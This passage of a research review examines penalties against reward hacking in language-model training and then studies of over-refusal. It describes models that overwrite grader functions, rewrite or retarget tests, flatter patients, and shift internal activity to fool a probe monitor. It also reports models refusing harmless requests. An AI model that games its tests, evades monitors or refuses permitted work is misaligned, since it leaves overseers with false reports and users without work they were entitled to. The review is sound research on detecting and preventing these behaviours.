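With the exact monitor, the penalty reduced exploits to about zero, and the model solved more new problems than one trained without the loophole. Screening also beat that baseline. The researchers didn't expect this and could only guess why, but the result shows that a penalty doesn't have to make a model worse at honest coding. However, LeetCode problems never require the model to write tests, so it could have stopped writing them without lowering its score.

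Comparing the screening and penalty runs comes close to measuring surface avoidance. The exact monitor flagged programs that replaced `run_tests` and failed the real tests, but not programs that replaced it and solved the problem. Under screening, attempts to replace the function grew more common during training, and the exploit rate rose gradually to 0.9%. Neither increase occurred in the penalty runs. The penalty therefore seems to have discouraged replacing the function even in correct programs, which the monitor never flagged. The gradient account predicts this, because both kinds of program begin with the choice to replace the function.

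The developers were happy with that spread, since a program should not replace its grader even when the program is correct. Because the model had almost never replaced the function before training, the penalty prevented a new habit rather than removing an old one. The penalty could have made a model that already wrote honest tests for users less likely to write them, but the benchmark did not check for that.

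### Why inaccurate monitors cost coding performance

The researchers also lowered the exact monitor's accuracy by flipping 10% or 30% of its verdicts at random. Across all the monitors, lower accuracy was associated with fewer solved problems. At equal accuracy, screening reduced the share of problems solved by 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). The researchers suggest that at 70% accuracy the model begins to avoid harmless parts of its programs. This is an inference, because they measured how many problems the model solved, not which parts of its programs became rarer.

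Noise could explain at least some of the loss. Random flags fall equally often on honest programs with and without tests, so on average they favour neither. They also leave the gap between a correct and an incorrect honest program at 3 points. But they add variance to the reward. If the model solves 20% of its problems, correctness contributes $3^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 1.44$ to that variance, and random flags at 70% accuracy contribute $3^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 1.89$. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct program over an incorrect one shrinks by about a third. On a problem that the model never solves, random flags produce an update that is pure noise, where 16 equal rewards would have produced none.

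Real monitors make errors that follow patterns, which a policy can learn. The judge caught 85–95% of exploits, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50%, so in a run where hardly any program cheats, it flagged about half of the honest ones. The policy could have learned to avoid whatever those programs had in common, possibly their length, since the judge did worse on long responses. The policy learned significantly less with the judge than with the probe or the exact monitor, but random errors would have the same effect, so the drop is not evidence that it learned to avoid surface features.

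An inaccurate monitor also changes what pays. If its accuracy is $a$ and the policy solves a share $q$ of its problems honestly, an exploit earns an average of $3.5-3a$ and an honest attempt earns $0.5+3q-3(1-a)$. Honesty pays better when

$$q > 2(1-a)$$

At 90% accuracy, the policy has to solve more than 20% of its problems, roughly the share Qwen3-4B solved on the training set before training. One of the three penalty runs at this accuracy ended in widespread exploitation. The researchers note that a larger penalty would probably have prevented this, but would also have punished wrongly flagged programs more. At 70% accuracy, the policy would have to solve more than 60%, yet none of the three penalty runs ended in widespread exploitation. The formula gives the reward for exploiting, but it can't predict whether a policy will discover the exploit.

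The benchmark also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add a system prompt that encourages the exploit during training and remove it afterwards. Results varied widely between runs. After the prompt was removed, some models rarely used the exploit, while others used it almost as much as models trained without any countermeasure. The prompt that best prevented the exploit also reduced coding performance the most.

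### Monitors that know less about the exploit

The 2025 benchmark ran each condition only three times, and the follow-up is less encouraging. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) ran each condition ten times, for twice as many steps, and added two environments outside coding. In the 2025 benchmark, the probe was trained on examples of this exploit, and the judge's instructions listed it. In the follow-up, the probe was trained on other datasets, and the judge's instructions described cheating only in general terms.

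Most runs that used these monitors for penalties still ended in exploitation. The model trained against the probe solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained model. The one trained against the judge solved slightly more, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. Penalties based on a probe trained on exploits from earlier runs in the same environment did suppress exploitation, which fits the 2025 results. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward and Hu, 2026) similarly reports that, with an imperfect monitor, neither penalties nor screening stopped the model from learning the unintended behaviour.

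Monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's robustness during training may matter more than its accuracy before training.

The experiment with the judge also tracked surface features, though only within exploits. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of exploits without a monitor and in 29% with the judge. Printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. The penalty therefore made test-like material more common, which is the opposite of surface avoidance. These features may have spread because they make an exploit look innocent. Both were more common in exploits that the judge missed, but the correlations were only about −0.03, so this may explain little of the rise.

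Very strong penalties caused another kind of damage. In one setup, a correct answer earned 3 points, and the penalty grew with the probe's score up to 6 points. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers. Wong and colleagues interpret this as fooling the probe, because the model's internal activity shifted until the probe's scores fell. Under these rewards, a correct program earns less than an incorrect one if the probe scores it more than half the scale higher. Training then favors avoiding whatever raises the probe's score, even if that includes working code.

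They advise developers to set monitors to catch more exploits, even if that means more false alarms. This reduced exploitation in their experiments, where light or infrequent penalties had little effect. But it is risky if the false alarms cluster on one feature, and an overall performance score might not reveal the problem. They also recommend mixing easier problems into the training set, which does not carry this risk. When they did this, exploits took over in 60% of unmonitored runs instead of all of them, presumably because honest attempts earned more reward.

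In one of the new environments, the exploit has a harmless counterpart. The model answers medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis, and half of the suggestions are wrong. It earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, which is the exploit. The corresponding surface feature is agreement with the patient, which is correct when the patient is right.

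Wong and colleagues' improved interventions reduced this exploit by 22.4% with a probe and 23.2% with a judge, compared with unmonitored training. Overall accuracy fell by 1.2% with the probe and did not change with the judge. A policy that had learned to contradict every patient would have done much worse, so severe surface avoidance is unlikely. A milder form is possible, because accuracy should have risen if the model had replaced its flattering answers with correct ones. Either it replaced them with other wrong answers, or it gained accuracy when patients were wrong and lost some when they were right. Reporting accuracy separately for questions where the patient was right and where the patient was wrong would show which happened.

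### Penalizing file tampering in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* uses a number puzzle instead of programming exercises. The model must combine a few numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns two files, one with the puzzle and its answer and one with the test, and earns a point if the test passes. An exploit is any response that passes the returned test without solving the original puzzle. In one puzzle, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. One model changed the target to 175, which it could reach, and another rewrote the test to accept anything.

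The comparison of countermeasures used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Reinforcement learning without a countermeasure then raised the exploit rate to 96%. In the penalty runs, a correct answer earned 1, an exploit earned $1-p$ and a failed test earned 0, with the penalty $p$ set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Even at the largest penalty, an exploit still earned more than an honest failure. The two would be equal only at a penalty of 1, which the paper discusses as a limiting case but the researchers did not try.

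An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $q$ earns more reward on average than an exploit when $q > 1-p$. With penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the policy therefore has to solve more than 75%, 50% or 25% of the puzzles for honest attempts to earn more. This may be why larger penalties suppressed exploits better. Training can still favor exploits on the hardest puzzles, where $q$ is lowest, but all three penalties brought the exploit rate below 20%.

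Other countermeasures also reduced exploits, but they hurt honest performance more than penalties did. Telling the model not to modify the test file reduced exploits faster than penalties did, but the share of puzzles the model solved honestly fell to zero under the stricter wording and settled near 40% under the milder one. Someone tracking only the exploit rate might have chosen the stricter prompt. Inoculation prompting almost eliminated exploits once the researchers removed the prompt, a better result than in the `run_tests` benchmark. However, honest solutions dropped early in training and only partly recovered, whereas with penalties honest performance recovered and kept improving.

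The researchers got the best result by removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning. Exploits then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

The penalty also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems. The researchers gave the model problems from two collections, HumanEval and LeetCode, showed it a few of the tests, and had a language-model judge look for cheating among the solutions that passed those tests. As the training penalty increased, the share of these solutions that the judge flagged as cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

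Cheating on these problems usually meant writing the visible answers directly into the program, whereas the penalized exploit was tampering with files. The model therefore learned more than "don't edit the test file". Hard-coded answers here correspond to a program in the constructed case that disables the grader without any test code. The result suggests that the model learned the right lesson. However, the model cheated in only 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions before any of this training, so the penalty may just have weakened the general tendency to cheat that unpenalized training would have strengthened.

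The experiment can't show whether the model also became reluctant to make legitimate edits to test files, such as fixing a broken test when a user asks. Solving the puzzle never requires changing the test, so a model that refused to edit test files could still get a perfect score.

### Penalizing habits in counselling and fiction

Some exploits do harm only when a model uses them habitually. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, to write counselling replies and, separately, short stories. The reward came from models trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Training on this reward alone kept raising the score, but quality on outside benchmarks eventually declined. By the end of training, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost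 every story contained the word "galactic".

Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties as such habits appear. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 outputs with their scores, looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour, and describes at most one new pattern to penalize. A second language model checks every output against the current list, and each match costs half a point:

$$r = r_{\text{preference}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalized patterns found})$$

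The benchmark scales run from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. In the table, "best" is the highest score at any checkpoint and "late" is the average score over the last quarter of training.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

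Dynalize's late scores beat the best checkpoints of ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it. About half of the late counselling gain comes from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which measures whether replies avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure, and this is close to what the penalties target. Scores on the other four criteria, including clinical accuracy, improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The patients were simulated and the raters were language models, but two further raters found gains at least as large.

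Baldo and colleagues point out that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but starting most replies with it is not. The penalty can't distinguish these cases because the model that applies it sees one reply at a time. It therefore penalizes every occurrence, and the penalty stays in force until no output in a batch triggers it. Until then, using a pattern raises the reward only in replies where it adds more than half a point to the preference model's score, and those are not necessarily the replies where it would help a patient.

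A version of the experiment with longer conversations makes the mismatch worse. The model writes up to four replies in each conversation and gets one penalty for each penalized pattern, no matter how many of the replies contain it. Starting one reply with "Okay" therefore carries the same penalty as starting all four with it, so the model can reduce this penalty only by never starting a reply that way.

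Several penalties can also apply to the same useful behaviour. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explanations of why a technique works or why a symptom matters, even though Dynalize checks new penalties for overlap with existing ones. Two of the five lapsed after a few steps. If the other three applied to the same reply, it would lose 1.5 points, while the preference model gave the average reply late in training only about 1 point. Several of the descriptions limit the penalty to explanations the patient didn't ask for, but this depends on how well the model applying the penalty follows that limit.

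After training on the preference reward alone, a counselling reply contained more than four penalized patterns on average, almost three times as many as at the start, which implies a starting average of roughly one and a half. After training with Dynalize, the average was below two. Overall, the penalties seem to have kept these patterns near their original frequency rather than far below it, but individual patterns may still have become too rare. The main results compare the patterns' frequency with that under unpenalized training, which shows how much overuse the penalties removed but can't detect underuse. A test for underuse would need conversations that call for a penalized pattern, such as one in which a patient asks how a breathing exercise is supposed to help.

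Correcting the reward model instead did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 preference pairs aimed at the discovered patterns and trained a new reward model for counselling, but the policy exploited that one too, mostly in different ways.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to plant a harmless feature beside a penalized exploit and then test the model on the feature alone, and a brief search of arXiv for work since June 2025 found none. Existing results are fairly good evidence that a penalty with an accurate monitor doesn't have to harm honest performance on the task it was applied to, since this held for both LeetCode problems and number puzzles. But neither task requires the harmless counterpart of its exploit (an honest test or a legitimate edit to a test file). The medical questions do, but their published accuracy combines the cases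 that would have to be separated.

Researchers could run a first check in the environment that Wong and colleagues have released. They would train one model with the `run_tests` penalty and another without the loophole, ask both for a sorting function with unit tests, and count how often each one writes the tests. Qwen3-4B rarely defines a test function in its LeetCode answers, so a stronger version would first train the model to include honest tests in many of those answers, which would give the penalty an existing habit to weaken.

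## How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

Nobody has planted a harmless feature beside a penalized exploit, but researchers have run similar experiments on refusals. Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests often also refuse harmless ones that share some of the same words. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a model that correctly refused to explain how to blow up a house but also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The harmful purpose corresponds to the exploit, and the words "blow up" correspond to test code. Researchers can measure the spread directly by writing as many harmless requests with those words as they need.

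Refusal training differs from penalizing a reward exploit in two ways. First, refusal training usually pairs each harmful request with a refusal and makes that refusal more likely, whereas a penalty makes something the policy wrote less likely without specifying what should replace it. Second, suspicious wording comes from the user, so a model can't make it rarer by refusing, whereas the policy writes the test code itself, and if it stops, it also stops producing the honest tests that could correct the mistake. Research on refusals is therefore better evidence about how models generalize from ambiguous examples than about coarse credit or badly set rewards.

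### Tests for over-refusal

Most measurements of over-refusal use lists of harmless requests that look harmful. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes XSTest as the first test suite designed for this purpose. XSTest contains 250 hand-written harmless requests of ten types, and 200 harmful requests that contrast with them. A model that reacts to wording treats both sets alike, when it should answer the harmless requests and refuse the harmful ones.

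OR-Bench is much larger because language models wrote its requests. It has about 80,000 harmless requests in ten categories, including a subset that is still hard for strong models. A separate set of toxic requests identifies models that answer everything.

A model can also avoid a request without openly refusing it, and a search for phrases such as "I cannot" misses any refusal that doesn't use them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training methods, tested its models on 214 requests from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. Another language model labelled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, with both kinds of refusal counted.

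*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 requests from ten public test suites and found the classic over-refusal suites close to saturated, so these older tests have little left to measure in current models. Narrower tests still find plenty of over-refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models prompts about biological research, including 12 it classed as benign, and ran each prompt five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of the benign runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. Under four other framings of the prompts, the rates ranged from 83.3% to 100% for Opus 4.7 and from 41.7% to 61.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

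Twelve prompts are too few for a precise estimate, and we can't tell from these figures why the models refused. A developer might accept many false refusals in biology because one harmful answer could do so much damage. Those refusals would then be deliberate policy rather than something the model mislearned. A low refusal rate isn't a sign of good judgment either, since Mistral Large 3 refused in only 0.6% of its runs across all the prompts, including those outside the benign group.

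### Refusing what is left of a harmful request

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from harmful requests besides their harmfulness. They asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each training request, then rewrite the request to keep those events but remove the harm. They call the rewritten requests *refusal triggers*. For example, a request asking how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became one asking how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o refused to answer a rewritten request, the researchers tried again with another random seed.

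GPT-4o then paraphrased each trigger at three distances. The closest paraphrase kept all the events and objects, the next could drop one of them, and the most distant could drop any number. At the greatest distance, the filing cabinet was gone, leaving only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

Xue and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, so nearly all refusals afterwards came from their own training. That training minimized a weighted sum of two losses:

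$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse harmful requests}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer harmless requests}}$$

The table gives the share of harmless test requests that the model refused.

| Test request | Before training | Harmful examples only (α = 1) | Mixed examples (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
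| May drop one element | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| May drop any elements | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The results for harmful examples alone are not very informative, because nothing in training only on refusals discourages a model from refusing everything. With mixed examples, rewording the requests made almost no difference to refusals, so the model was responding more to their content than to their exact words. Dropping some of that content reduced refusals, but the model still refused 45% of the most distant paraphrases.

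After training with a slightly different method, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 66.9% of the triggers and 31.7% of the most distant paraphrases. Part of that gap existed before the training, when the model refused 22.2% of the triggers and 3.2% of the distant paraphrases.

The researchers also examined the Llama 2 model's internal activity after training it on harmful examples alone. They represented each request by the activity at its last token and compared requests by cosine similarity, averaged over layer 15 and all later layers. For each request in Koala, a collection of general instructions, they found the 5 to 20 most similar triggers. Requests the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than requests it answered were to theirs.

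Xue and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the triggers anchor refusals. The result fits their account, but a trigger shares most of its content with the harmful request it came from, so the refused requests may have been close to the harmful originals themselves. Activity at the last token may also reflect whether the model will refuse, so two requests could look similar because it refuses both.

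### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

Xue and colleagues' remedy is to put the triggers into the training data with helpful answers. A simple calculation shows why this could work better than adding ordinary harmless requests. Suppose a phrase such as "create a video" appears in $n_h$ harmful and $n_b$ harmless training requests. A model that decided from this phrase alone would minimize the loss by refusing with probability

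$$\frac{\alpha n_h}{\alpha n_h + (1-\alpha)\,n_b}$$

If the phrase appears in four harmful requests and no harmless ones, this probability is 100%, even if the data include thousands of harmless requests without the phrase. Adding four harmless requests with the phrase lowers it to 20% at $\alpha = 0.2$. To reduce the loss further, the model has to use something other than the phrase, such as the request's purpose.

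The experiment compared 248 matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. These are the results for the Llama 3 model:

| Test set | Measure | Before training | With generic examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, general instructions | Refused | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | Refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
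| GSM8K, grade-school maths | Refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K, database queries | Refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | Refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful | Complied | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | Complied | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful | Complied | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The model refused almost every grade-school maths problem when trained with generic examples, but almost none when trained with about a ninetieth as many matched examples. Xue and colleagues suggest that words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous elsewhere but are easy to recognize as harmless in technical requests. This might explain the results for database queries, but it hardly applies to grade-school maths. This is a guess, but the model trained on Alpaca may have learned to answer only requests that looked like Alpaca's.

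The paper claims that the matched examples brought refusals below their level before training, but its results contradict this. The Llama 3 model still refused more often than before training on all five harmless test sets. So did a similar Qwen2.5 model, except on maths problems, where it refused none before or after training. Refusals did fall below their starting level in two results from experiments with other training methods. The paper's combined score doesn't show whether the claim is right, because the same untrained model scores 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another.

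Matched examples also made the model somewhat less safe. It complied with 8.0% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 1.4% after training with generic examples. The true figures may be lower, because Xue and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as compliance, even if it was useless.

The harmless examples had to match the harmful ones closely. When the researchers trained with paraphrases that could drop one element, the model refused 54.6% of the Koala requests, almost as many as with Alpaca. Its compliance with SORRY-Bench requests fell to 3.5%. This suggests that ordinary programs would be poor counterexamples for a penalty on fake tests, and that honest tests closely resembling the fakes would do more to keep the model from avoiding test code.

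One experiment replaced the example refusals with a reward, which makes it more like an exploit penalty. The researchers trained the model with PPO, another policy-gradient method, using a reward based on a rule that checked whether each response was harmful. With generic harmless data, the model still refused no maths problems, and its refusals of database queries rose only from 0.8% to 2.1%. But its refusals of the lookalike requests in the hard OR-Bench subset rose from 16.8% to 98.5%. If an exploit penalty spread in the same way, a general coding benchmark would not show it.

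Matched examples reduced refusals in this experiment too, to 57.1% on the hard OR-Bench subset. But compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 8.2% to 25.3%, a much larger increase than in the experiment with example refusals. Both results come from a single model.

### Stock refusals and reasons

Kim and Kim used a published safety dataset in which about 89% of the responses begin with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and then give a reason. They kept the requests the same but rewrote 256 of the responses in several ways, and mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers. They trained four base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse requests, on these mixtures.

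One version kept both the stock refusal and the reason, and another kept only the reason. In a third, the reason also named the requested act, beginning with "Counterfeiting money is illegal" rather than "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". The table shows the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered.

| Model | Stock refusal and reason | Reason alone | Reason that names the act |
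|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 71% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 49% | 75% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 65% | 72% |

The judge, another language model, counted a response as an answer only if it did what the user asked, and its judgments agreed well with human ratings. A search for refusal phrases would be less strict, because a model trained only on reasons could lecture the user without using any such phrase and still be counted as answering.

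Removing the stock refusal made the models only slightly less safe. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests, Llama's compliance rose from 2% to 6% when trained on reasons alone, and Mistral's from 0% to 6%. A second judge, GPT-5.1, rated compliance at no more than 2% for every model trained this way. Kim and Kim also report negligible effects on general ability, but on grade-school maths, Qwen scored about seven points lower with reasons alone than with the stock refusal, and Gemma scored about six points higher.

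The length of the training answers doesn't explain the difference. Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, which made it about as long as a stock refusal, and the models still answered far more harmless requests than models trained on stock refusals alone. The position of the stock phrase did matter. Llama answered 60% of the XSTest requests when the phrase came after the reason and 39% when it came before.

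When refusals share a stock opening, the first few words of a response determine whether the model helps. Kim and Kim measured the model's uncertainty about its first token by entropy, which is zero when the model is certain. On harmless XSTest requests, Llama's average entropy was 0.25 after training with stock refusals and 0.84 after training with reasons alone. Some of this gap is inevitable because stock refusals, unlike reasons, tend to begin alike.

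The researchers then blanked out one token of the request at a time to see which tokens affected the first token of the response. They sorted the results for 79 XSTest requests by hand. After training with stock refusals, the model relied mainly on risky-sounding words in 48 requests and on uninformative words in 24. After training with reasons alone, it relied on meaningful parts of the request in 78 of the 79.

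A fixed phrase can cause much of this damage even if it has nothing to do with refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason in the training data, the share of XSTest requests that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%. The other three models also answered fewer. When a user asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, the model trained on reasons alone recommended epoxy putty and gave instructions, while the one trained with the polite opening thanked the user and recommended a plumber. A fixed opening is an easy pattern to learn, and once the model has written a phrase that always preceded a reason to refuse in training, it is likely to continue with one.

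Varying the refusal wording, which should help if the fixed wording is the problem, had mixed results. With 15 different refusal phrases, Llama answered 55% of the XSTest requests instead of 39%, and Mistral answered 63% instead of 49%. Qwen improved by only six points, and Gemma did not improve. Mistral also complied with more harmful requests on AdvBench, another test set, going from 1% to 10%. Stock refusals also mislead some safety classifiers.

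The effect of stock refusals also appeared without any training. Kim and Kim prompted three of the base models with a few example conversations, some of which showed responses to harmful requests. Llama answered 81% of the harmless XSTest requests when those responses gave only reasons, but 52% when they also included stock refusals. The model's weights never changed, so this difference came from how it generalized from the two sets of examples and not from coarse credit.

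### The keyword experiment

The experiments with stock refusals changed all the safety examples at once. Kim and Kim tested whether a model could learn to associate a refusal with a particular word. They chose five words that often appear in both harmful requests and harmless lookalikes: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They then assembled 256 harmful training requests, with about 51 containing each word.

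They then made five versions of the training data. In the "drug" version, only responses to requests containing "drug" began with a stock refusal, and the rest gave only a reason. The other four versions did the same for the other words. A sixth model, trained on reasons alone, served as the control. All six models trained on the same harmful requests and reasons, and differed only in which word, if any, was paired with the stock refusal.

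For the test, Kim and Kim collected 50 harmless requests for each word. They took some from existing test sets, adapted others and wrote the rest, and made sure that none appeared in the training data. These are the shares that Llama-3.1-8B answered:

| Stock refusals attached to | "drug" requests | "kill" requests | "money" requests | "steal" requests | "shoot" requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
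| No word | 80% | 82% | 60% | 64% | 88% |
| "drug" | **70%** | 86% | 42% | 70% | 88% |
| "kill" | 80% | **76%** | 42% | 64% | 88% |
| "money" | 86% | 80% | **36%** | 64% | 88% |
| "steal" | 86% | 84% | 42% | **52%** | 90% |
| "shoot" | 80% | 80% | 42% | 64% | **72%** |

Attaching the stock refusal to a word made the model answer fewer harmless requests containing that word. Some of the individual differences are small, such as the drop of three requests out of 50 for "kill", but the pattern is convincing because it recurs in all four models. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and word, the version that targeted the word answered the smallest share of harmless requests containing it, and in the other two it tied for the smallest.

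Kim and Kim describe the results for the other words as largely unchanged, but "money" is a clear exception. The share of "money" requests that Llama answered fell from 60% to 42% whenever the stock refusal was paired with a different word. Pairing the refusal with "money" itself lowered the share only a little further, to 36%, so three quarters of the decline did not depend on the association between the word and the refusal.

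Averaging over the five words separates the general effect of including stock refusals from the effect of attaching them to a particular word:

| Model | No stock refusals | Stock refusals on a different word | Stock refusals on the tested word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 76.0% | 70.9% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.8% | 58.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 52.5% | 44.4% |

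Most of the decline for Llama was specific to the tested word, but almost half of the decline for Gemma and Qwen also appeared when the stock refusals were paired with a different word. A similar comparison after an exploit penalty could help show whether a model that writes fewer tests has learned to avoid test code in particular or has become more reluctant in general.

This is the most direct demonstration that an incidental association in the training data can make a model avoid a harmless feature. But the experiment measures only the part of over-refusal that depends on where the stock phrase appears. The control models, trained on reasons alone, still failed to answer 24% to 41% of the harmless requests. They had also learned to refuse harmful requests containing these words, and the experiment can't show how much that contributed to the failures.

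### Refusals that depend on who is asking about what

Words that don't sound dangerous can also increase refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked 16 open models to take on a persona, such as "a Black person" or "a woman", and classify texts as that person would. They tested 15 personas and nine prompt phrasings on three tasks. On average, the models refused 1.4% of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6% when rating politeness and 14.7% when rating offensiveness.

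Personas had a large effect on some models. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.3% of the offensiveness prompts that included a persona and none of those without one. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% when the persona was Black, 12.3% when it was white and 4.3% when it was a man. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that vulnerable groups are especially likely to face false refusals. The high rate for white personas suggests that many models were reacting to any mention of race.

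The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. In the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1%. Among Google's Gemma models, the rate rose from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13.2% for the later Gemma 2 9B. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Some refusals were arguably reasonable, since a model may have good reason to decline to guess what "a Black person" would find offensive.

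The study compared finished models, so it can't show which training examples produced the refusals. But it found that a harmless detail can have very different effects depending on the task. So if a test for surface avoidance asks for unit tests in only one kind of program, it could miss avoidance that appears in another.

### Pushing a model to refuse one topic

Developers sometimes want a model to refuse a whole topic. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tried to make Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking refuse questions about politics without retraining it. They compared its internal activity on prompts it refused, many of them about Chinese politics, with its activity on prompts it answered. They used the difference to compute a vector for each of several layers, then added these vectors to the model's activity as it wrote, a technique called *steering*.

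Before steering, the model refused 25% of a set of questions about world politics. Mild steering raised this to almost 50% and had little effect on refusals of 100 general prompts. Stronger steering raised it to 72% and modestly increased refusals of the general prompts. When the researchers aimed for 100%, the model refused most of the general prompts as well.

Steering the same model in the opposite direction reduced its refusals of sensitive questions about China from 92.4% to 23.8%, while it still refused 99% of harmful requests. In a model with 4 billion parameters, similar steering also cut refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 55%. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that larger models represent different kinds of refusal more separately, though these two models also differ in design.

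Smaller models seem to have something like a shared control for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors from 11 kinds of prompts that call for a refusal or a similar response, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests for abilities the model lacks. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but steering with any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. At the strength reported for Gemma-2-9B, each vector made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 92% of the harmless ones. Both rates were 50% before steering because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. The choice of vector mainly affected how the model worded its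 refusals.

A shared control like this would help explain why attaching stock refusals to one word also made the model answer fewer requests containing other words. But steering adds the same vector whatever the user asks, while training can make the change depend on the request. Steering may therefore overstate how far refusals would spread if a model were trained to refuse one topic.

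## Finding the failure and correcting it

After penalizing an exploit, developers can adapt over-refusal tests by giving the model requests that call for the exploit's surface feature but offer nothing to exploit.

The exploit rate, which developers already track, can't replace this test because it can fall for two different reasons. In the constructed case, it is the share of programs with a test function multiplied by the share of those functions that are fake. In the example with 16 programs, these shares were 37.5% and two thirds, so the exploit rate was 25%. The policy could lower the rate to 1% by faking only 2.7% of its test functions while writing them as often as before, or by still faking two thirds of them but writing them in only 1.5% of its programs. The number of problems solved could also be the same in both cases if no problem requires tests.

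### Building matched prompts

Suppose the developers collect 500 programming tasks and write two requests for each: one for a function with unit tests, and a control for the same function with a short usage example. The control also includes an extra piece of work because a model has more chances to leave something out when it is asked to do more. Nothing grades the programs, so the model can't gain anything by faking a test.

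*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also changed one detail at a time, but to identify exploits. The researchers hid the correct answer to a maths problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID, and then replaced it with a wrong answer. If the model solved the problem when the hidden answer was correct but failed when it was wrong, they counted its answer as an exploit, however plausible its reasoning looked.

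Developers should count more than open refusals as avoidance. A model might leave out the tests, explain how to check the function by hand, ask whether the user really wants tests, or write tests that check nothing. Developers can catch empty tests by running them on a deliberately broken copy of the function. They need equally strict rules for the usage examples. The tasks should cover several kinds of program. Some prompts should copy the format of the training environment and others should look like ordinary chats, because the habit may appear in only some of these settings.

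These 1,000 requests cover the two combinations in which no exploit is possible. For the other two, the developers can leave the loophole open in an isolated copy of the environment and count how often the model replaces `run_tests` and how often it cheats without test code.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the penalized model avoids 30 of the 500 requests for tests (6%) and 10 of the 500 requests for usage examples (2%). The difference is 4 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

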